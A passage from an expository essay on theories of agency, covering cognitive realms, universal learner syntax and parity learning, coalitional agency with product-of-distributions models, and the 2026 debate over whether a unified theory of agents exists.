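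Engineers have begun to use category theory to organise software built around language models. Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, defines separate categories for transformers, for agents and for the workflows that coordinate agents. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) connects categorical descriptions of networks to working code, with the aim of automating their analysis. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares agent software with networks of genes by their inputs, outputs and connections, but denies that the mechanisms are the same. Banu derives four predictions about teams of agents, including one about how errors grow, and finds them qualitatively consistent with published benchmarks.

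*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) applies the framework of de los Riscos and colleagues most directly. It treats a translation between architectures as a compiler that converts one agent program into another. The original program may come with certificates, each recording a theorem, its parameters and evidence that the program satisfies it. Preserving composition does not guarantee that these certificates remain valid, so the compiler rechecks each one.

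## Whether one theory can cover every kind of general mind

Even if one language can describe every architecture, general minds might come in several kinds, each needing its own theory. In *Are there cognitive realms?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022) asks whether there are radically different ways of thinking, each with no limit on what it can come to understand.

### Cognitive realms

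A cognitive realm is a whole system of thinking that is unbounded, meaning it can master any subject and reach any achievable goal. It also differs from other realms in what produces a mind's concepts, skills and ways of learning. Two engineers who know different programming languages are not in different realms, because they learned the languages in much the same way. Mathematics has its own habits of thought, but Benson-Tilsen calls it a micro-realm because it deals with only one kind of subject. None of the three delivery controllers is in a realm, since none can go beyond its task.

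Benson-Tilsen has no clear example of two realms and calls the essay especially speculative. One candidate is evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without having anything like beliefs. Its method is always to make some genes more common and others less common. Evolution certainly differs fundamentally from human thought, but it is probably not unbounded. It can reach a design only through a series of organisms that each survive and reproduce, whereas an engineer can work on a machine that is useless until it is finished.

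Another possible exception is a mind that believes whatever some authority tells it. Such a mind could still act sensibly on its beliefs. A Bayesian can describe it as starting out almost certain that the authority is right. The description is strained, but if it works, one theory covers both this mind and an ordinary one.

### Specialisation and shared limits

The best argument for realms is that specialisation can reinforce itself. If a team writes all its software so that no function alters the data it receives, a function that does will cause errors elsewhere in the program. Each new function written in this style gives the team more reason to keep to it. Benson-Tilsen suggests that minds may work in the same way, because the usefulness of a new concept or habit depends on those the mind already has. A mixture of two specialised systems may also be worse than either original. In the card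 game Magic: The Gathering, half of one excellent deck combined with half of another usually makes a poor deck, because the cards in each half depend on cards left out.

This would explain why intermediate minds are rare, but it does not show that the specialised ones need separate theories. Programs in either style can compute the same functions. Benson-Tilsen's other example is Hebrew. Most Hebrew words come from three-letter roots, perhaps because the grammar is built around such roots, which leads speakers to coin more of them. People routinely translate between Hebrew and English even though the two have developed into different systems.

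However, some limits apply to every mind. No mind can get more information from its data than the data contain, or solve a problem that requires a trillion steps of computation in fewer. All minds therefore face some of the same pressures. Benson-Tilsen also considers strategy-stealing, the idea that a mind could do nearly as well as any other at any task by copying the other's methods. If so, realms would make little difference to performance.

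Shared limits don't imply a shared design, however. Bats and albatrosses face the same aerodynamics but have very different wings. The ability to copy another mind also removes fewer differences than it seems to, because one mind might be able to copy another only by running it as a separate program. The first mind would then get the right answers without understanding them, and might get them far too slowly. Whether realms matter therefore depends on how hard it is to translate one way of thinking into another.

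### The syntax and semantics of a learner

Vanessa Kosoy states this question more precisely in a review of Benson-Tilsen's essay. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda studies agents as learning algorithms, which the review classifies by their "semantics" and "syntax". A learner's semantics is the type of object it learns, the data or feedback it receives, and how its success is measured. Its syntax is its class of hypotheses and the probability it initially assigns to each.

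Differences in semantics between kinds of agent might not last. A reinforcement learner, for instance, tries to earn reward, and other kinds learn different things by different standards. Kosoy thinks it plausible that most of these kinds are reflectively unstable, meaning that such an agent would eventually turn itself into another kind. If they all turned into the same kind, they would not be separate realms.

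For syntax, Kosoy asks whether any efficiently learnable syntax is universal, meaning that every other efficiently learnable syntax can be efficiently translated into it. "Efficiently" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy describes the question as wide open.

AIXI's list of all programs, weighted by length, is an obvious starting point, and a time limit on each program would make it computable. Exact Bayesian inference with such a list would still be too hard, because it would have to distinguish truly random sequences from pseudorandom ones. Short programs generate the pseudorandom sequences, but if cryptographers are right, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart from random ones. Manifund's *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta* is looking for a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov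 complexity, building on Kosoy's work on "frugal compositional languages".

### A rule-based learner and a neural network

Suppose the delivery robot's door has 20 switches beside it. The door is open when an odd number of certain switches are up, and the robot has to learn which ones count. A rule-based learner and a neural network both observe whether the door is open at random switch settings, then try to predict whether it will be open at new settings. The two learners have the same semantics but different syntaxes.

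There are about a million possible sets of switches, but a learner whose hypotheses are rules of this form doesn't need to try them all. With three switches, let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ each be 1 if the corresponding switch counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each sum below equals 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Switches up | Door | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Open | *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Closed | *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0 |
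| 3 | Open | *s*₃ = 1 |

The last equation shows that switch 3 counts, the second then shows that switch 2 does, and the first shows that switch 1 doesn't. With 20 switches, about 22 random observations are enough on average.

Rules of this form are called parities, and Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that full gradient descent, a common way of training neural networks, cannot learn them. This method adjusts the weights to improve the network's average performance over all settings at once. But any two different parities agree on exactly half of the settings, so a network with nearly the right set of switches gets no better average than one with a completely wrong set. A tiny amount of noise in the adjustments hides what little signal there is. With *n* switches, if *n* is large enough, the network does hardly better than guessing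 even after 2^(*n*/10) steps, about a billion for 300 switches.

Training on one example at a time keeps details that are lost when averaging over examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that a network of moderate size trained this way can match any efficient learner that works from examples. This is a step towards a universal syntax, but the proof depends on specially chosen starting weights that make the network emulate the other learner step by step. For parities, the network would in effect be solving the equations above, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would call an implementation of a symbolic system.

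Abbe and Sandon's result also covers only yes-or-no predictions, not agents that act. One starting network can work for all learners whose data and running time stay below a chosen power of *n*, but a higher power needs a different network. They don't prove anything as general about networks with random starting weights, the kind engineers usually train.

Translation in the other direction can also make a description much longer. Suppose the door instead opens when at least 13 of 25 switches are up. A single artificial neuron can represent this rule by giving every switch the same weight and setting a threshold. A learner that can only list rules such as "if these 13 switches are up, the door is open" needs 5,200,300 of them. Letting it use a rule that counts the switches would solve the problem but would change its syntax. A universal syntax would have to express the rules for both doors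 briefly, along with everything else that any efficient learner can learn.

### What either answer would mean

If a universal syntax exists, a common theory could study it and treat rule-based learners and neural networks as two ways of writing hypotheses that the syntax can also express. The theory would cover all learners but could still ignore any difference in their speed that does not grow too fast. For example, if an efficient learner needs a thousand steps, a learner that takes the cube of that time, a billion steps, also counts as efficient.

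If no universal syntax exists, a theory built on one class of hypotheses leaves out some learners. Some results could still apply to all learners, since some theorems don't involve hypotheses. Richens and colleagues, for example, assume only that the agent is competent at enough goals. Kosoy concludes only that the fewer realms there are, the more we should expect a theory of agents to have one natural choice of syntax.

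Kosoy also thinks that AI researchers may need to care about only one realm. People can plausibly invent only learning algorithms whose syntax is no stronger than the human brain's, because inventing an algorithm suggests that the brain's syntax can already express it. This is reasonable in theory, since a person with enough paper could carry out a network's training by hand. But a person doing one multiplication a minute would need about two billion years to match one second of work by a machine that does 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, so people will never learn a hypothesis that they could reach only in this way.

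### Agents made of agents

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 looking for a scale-free theory of agents, which would apply equally to the parts of a person's mind, the person, a company and a country. In his version, which he calls coalitional agency, an agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and these may themselves consist of smaller agents.

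Ngo's starting point is a weakness in expected-utility theory. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many of ten cakes they get, and want to merge into one agent. A standard theorem, due to John Harsanyi, requires the merged agent to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice gets *a* cakes and her weight is *w*, that average is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)(10 − *a*).

The merged agent's utility is highest at *a* = 10 if *w* is above one half and at *a* = 0 if *w* is below it. If *w* is exactly one half, the agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, and even the smallest bribe could decide how they are divided. It can never prefer five each on the grounds of fairness.

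One reply is that Alice and Bob could agree to give all the cakes to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply. If neither knows who that will be, both can expect more cake. Ngo answers that such a deal rewards Alice and Bob for lying about their costs and gives the loser a reason to break it. By contrast, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses, each does best by following the procedure. Ngo therefore expects agents to bargain over procedures instead of one shared utility function. He suggests prediction markets for combining beliefs, auctions for choosing plans and votes for settling values.

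The cake example shows that a weighted average is a poor contract between people who can lie or leave, but it shows less about parts of one mind, which may be unable to do either. Ngo also borrows active inference's view of goals as predictions, but thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals within one agent.

### Requirements for a theory of groups

*Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) sets similar requirements. The theory must use the same type of object at every level, which rules out a formalism in which agents vote and produce a "contract", because a contract is not an agent. It must be able to describe real situations, such as a group that gains power at its members' expense. Its objects must also represent something like beliefs and goals. Kulveit hopes for a breakthrough like the discovery in game theory that board games, business and war share one mathematical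 structure.

In practice, Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behavior, which is Dennett's intentional stance again. In a review of the post, Kosoy uses a toy model to give a more exact test, in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice.

Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Each may have a good reason, because a player who believes that the opponent will foresee any definite choice and win can do best by flipping. But the pair has no collective intent. Flipping gives each of the four results a probability of one quarter, and an average of four values can't exceed the highest of them. So whatever the pair wanted, at least one definite combination, such as two heads, would have served it as well or better.

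Kosoy calls this model extremely simplistic. Unlike many accounts of agency, it excludes some groups, but it readily counts individuals as agents. If we may attribute any belief we like, a robot that never moves can be an agent that expects every movement to end in disaster. Newell's knowledge level has the same problem, because a stone can be described as an agent whose goal is to lie still.

### A mathematical version

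Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turn part of the coalitional idea into theorems. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which likelier outcomes are also the ones it prefers. A group's distribution multiplies those of its members:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*

Here β₁ to βₙ are the members' weights, which sum to one, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. A member gains from joining if its average value of ln *P*ᵢ(*o*) is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

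Suppose one part of the delivery robot's controller favours speed and another favours care, and they have equal weight.

| Route | Speed part | Care part | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0.0103 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9794 |
| Slow | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.0103 |

Each part scores −0.674 alone and −0.605 in the group. Both gain because each almost rules out the other's extreme, which leaves the middle route they both like. If the two smallest probabilities were 0.001 instead, and the ones beside them 0.399, both parts would lose (−0.680 alone and −0.723 together). Averaging the original probabilities instead of multiplying them would give a much worse score of −2.33. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help some members without harming others.

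With only two outcomes, even multiplying the members' probabilities can't help one member without harming another. The group's probability for each outcome lies between the members' probabilities, so if both members favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, some groups benefit all their members, but no choice of weights can reconcile certain members.

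The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement, because a group is the same type of object as its members. If a member splits into smaller agents whose product reproduces its distribution, the larger group's distribution does not change. But a benefit at one scale may not extend to the scale below. Lee and colleagues prove that a member can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, as a country may gain from a trade treaty that ruins its farmers.

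Another theorem shows that the basic idea of a coalition is too easy to satisfy. Any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different sub-agents. The planner, a coin and a randomised lookup table all qualify, although nothing inside them has to correspond to the parts. Requiring every part to gain excludes some cases, including the coin, which has only two outcomes. But the theory still lacks an implementation relation, because this requirement doesn't connect the parts to anything in a machine. Lee and colleagues make clear that their sub-agents need not be identifiable circuits.

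Its treatment of preference is also narrow. When welfare is the logarithm of the agent's own probabilities, a farmer who expects drought must prefer drought. The general definitions allow a separate welfare function, but most of the theorems don't use it.

### Are all agents coalitions?

Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on the problems AIXI faces when it is part of its own environment, objects that some useful agents have no sub-agents. An example is a basic chess program, which searches for good moves using a fixed rule for evaluating positions. The claim that every agent is a coalition is false for such a program if the sub-agents have to exist in the machine, and trivial if it means only that any agent can be divided mathematically.

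Ngo answers that the division ends at agents with very simple tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, which can be ordinary utility maximisers. This saves the claim, but only for agents that have to form new concepts in complicated surroundings. In those agents, Ngo thinks, one part may produce a clever plan and another may warn that such plans usually fail, even though it can't assess the plan in the planner's terms. Parts with different concepts would then be useful because no single set of concepts captures everything that matters.

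Wyeth also points to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms, each with a specialised job. It works so well as a unit that people mistake it for a jellyfish. If the colony behaves as one agent, knowing about its parts adds little to a prediction of what it will do. That knowledge might still help to predict what happens when the colony is injured or its parts disagree, so Ngo's theory needs cases in which knowing the coalition improves predictions. Some of these should be cases that played no part in identifying the coalition.

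A correct scale-free theory could still leave out what people want to know about a particular agent. For example, it might imply that agents plan about as far ahead as they can expect to survive competition, and that things selected together cooperate. That would explain why a company that no rival can bankrupt within ten years makes ten-year investments, and why ants in a colony work together, but not how millions of people built a country that sends astronauts to the Moon, which depends on how humans in particular extend their values to strangers. The theory could cover every kind of agent and still need a separate account of human learning and history. This would be a serious defect only if the theory were meant to predict such things on its own.

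### The 2026 exchange about agency

*We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026) takes its title from a common saying in agent foundations, which Wyeth is about 65% confident is wrong. Statistics, economics, decision theory and learning theory already share many concepts for describing agents. Agency may resemble biological life, which has general principles such as evolution and hard limits set by thermodynamics, but also a great variety of mechanisms.

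In the comments, Ngo replies that the problem is with the present paradigm, expected-utility maximisation, and that its anomalies suggest a much better one exists. Physicists before Einstein could also have pointed to many successful equations that used space and time. Wyeth thinks expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, but sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and memory. Different theories may suit different aspects of bounded agents.

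Another participant argues that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds disappear. This is a sensible test for a proposed theory but, as Wyeth answers, it doesn't show that a clean one exists. Ngo's anomalies don't settle whether a single theory exists either. The difficulty of describing an agent that learns new concepts shows that expected-utility theory is incomplete, but either one successor or several unrelated theories might fill the gap.

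Benson-Tilsen notes that biologists who had just adopted Linnaeus's classification of species could have thought their subject now had its unifying principles. They could hardly have imagined what Darwin would add. This is a good reason not to treat a large literature on minds as evidence that the main ideas are already in place, but it isn't evidence that a comparable advance is coming.

Wyeth doubts that an elegant theory exists, citing intuitions from theoretical computer science. A theorem by Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, makes such doubts more precise. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, another program can run it and write the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor starts with 0 and then repeats the last digit it saw, the opposing program writes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor is wrong every time.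 The opposing program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more.

Legg also proves that, beyond some level of complexity, it is impossible to prove mathematically that any particular predictor has this power. He estimates that level at around 1,000 bits. But the sequences that cause the trouble are extraordinarily slow to compute. Given unlimited time, one simple predictor eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. More importantly, a theory about predictors doesn't have to be a powerful predictor. Legg's theorem covers every computable predictor and has a short proof. The result therefore rules out a simple algorithm that predicts every simple sequence,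 but not a simple theory of what prediction algorithms can do.

### Agents that enlarge their own theory

Wyeth argues that "agents invent theory, so agent theory keeps pulling more stuff into itself". If a theory of agents includes Bayesian probability because agents use it, the theory might also have to include the statistical methods that a clever agent would develop next, and so on without end.

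Much of this growth doesn't prevent a theory from covering every case, even if new content never stops appearing. A theory of how agents learn doesn't have to contain chess openings just because some agents discover them. Similarly, the theory of computation covers every program that anyone will ever write, although its central definition, the Turing machine, fits on a page.

The argument is stronger when an invention changes how the agent works. Suppose an agent starts with trial and error, discovers a better way to plan, and uses it from then on. A theory that described only trial and error would predict its later choices badly, although it might still explain how the agent found the new method. To predict those choices, the theory would have to include the planning method. Wyeth is right that nobody can list all such methods in advance, so the content of a finite theory will probably always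 be incomplete for agents that improve themselves.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that some detail will never reduce to general principles, but thinks a much deeper understanding is still possible. A laptop's operating system needs separate code for the keyboard, the screen and the wireless connection, but it is far easier to understand in the layers its programmers gave it than as raw machine code. Similarly, a theory of agents could explain how new methods fit together without containing every method.

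### The parts that stay the same

Benson-Tilsen suggests deciding what belongs in the theory by looking at what a mind converges to as it changes itself. The core consists of the elements that survive this process and determine the mind's ultimate effects. Anything minds tend to remove from themselves is probably not part of it. Some of the core may be common to all minds, such as Bayesian reasoning, and some may be specific to one mind or realm. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a personal decision never to torture anyone pointlessly, which might survive even radical self-improvement.

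This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the subject has no natural boundary, but stability doesn't guarantee that different minds share a core. For example, repeatedly replacing a number *x* with (*x* + 2/*x*)/2 approaches the square root of 2 when *x* starts at 1, but minus the square root of 2 when *x* starts at −1. Two minds could likewise revise themselves by the same method and end up with different cores because they began differently. A common theory could then describe the method of revision and the possible end points, but it would need facts about a mind's origins to predict which one that mind would reach.

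The criterion is also hard to apply before a mind has finished changing. Researchers could test it on a small scale by taking similar agents with different starting designs, predicting which features will survive self-modification, and then letting the agents modify themselves to check. If most features depended on the starting design, the shared core would be small.

Wyeth doubts that safety researchers need to find such a core. No method can verify every program, but engineers can write programs that they can verify, so they might also build one trustworthy mind without understanding minds in general. Benson-Tilsen agrees that researchers may not need to understand most minds, but thinks they need some more general understanding to know which parts of even one mind will last. That argument applies to minds that can rewrite themselves. The planner, the trained network and the lookup table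 can't, so all their parts are equally stable and the criterion doesn't single out any part.
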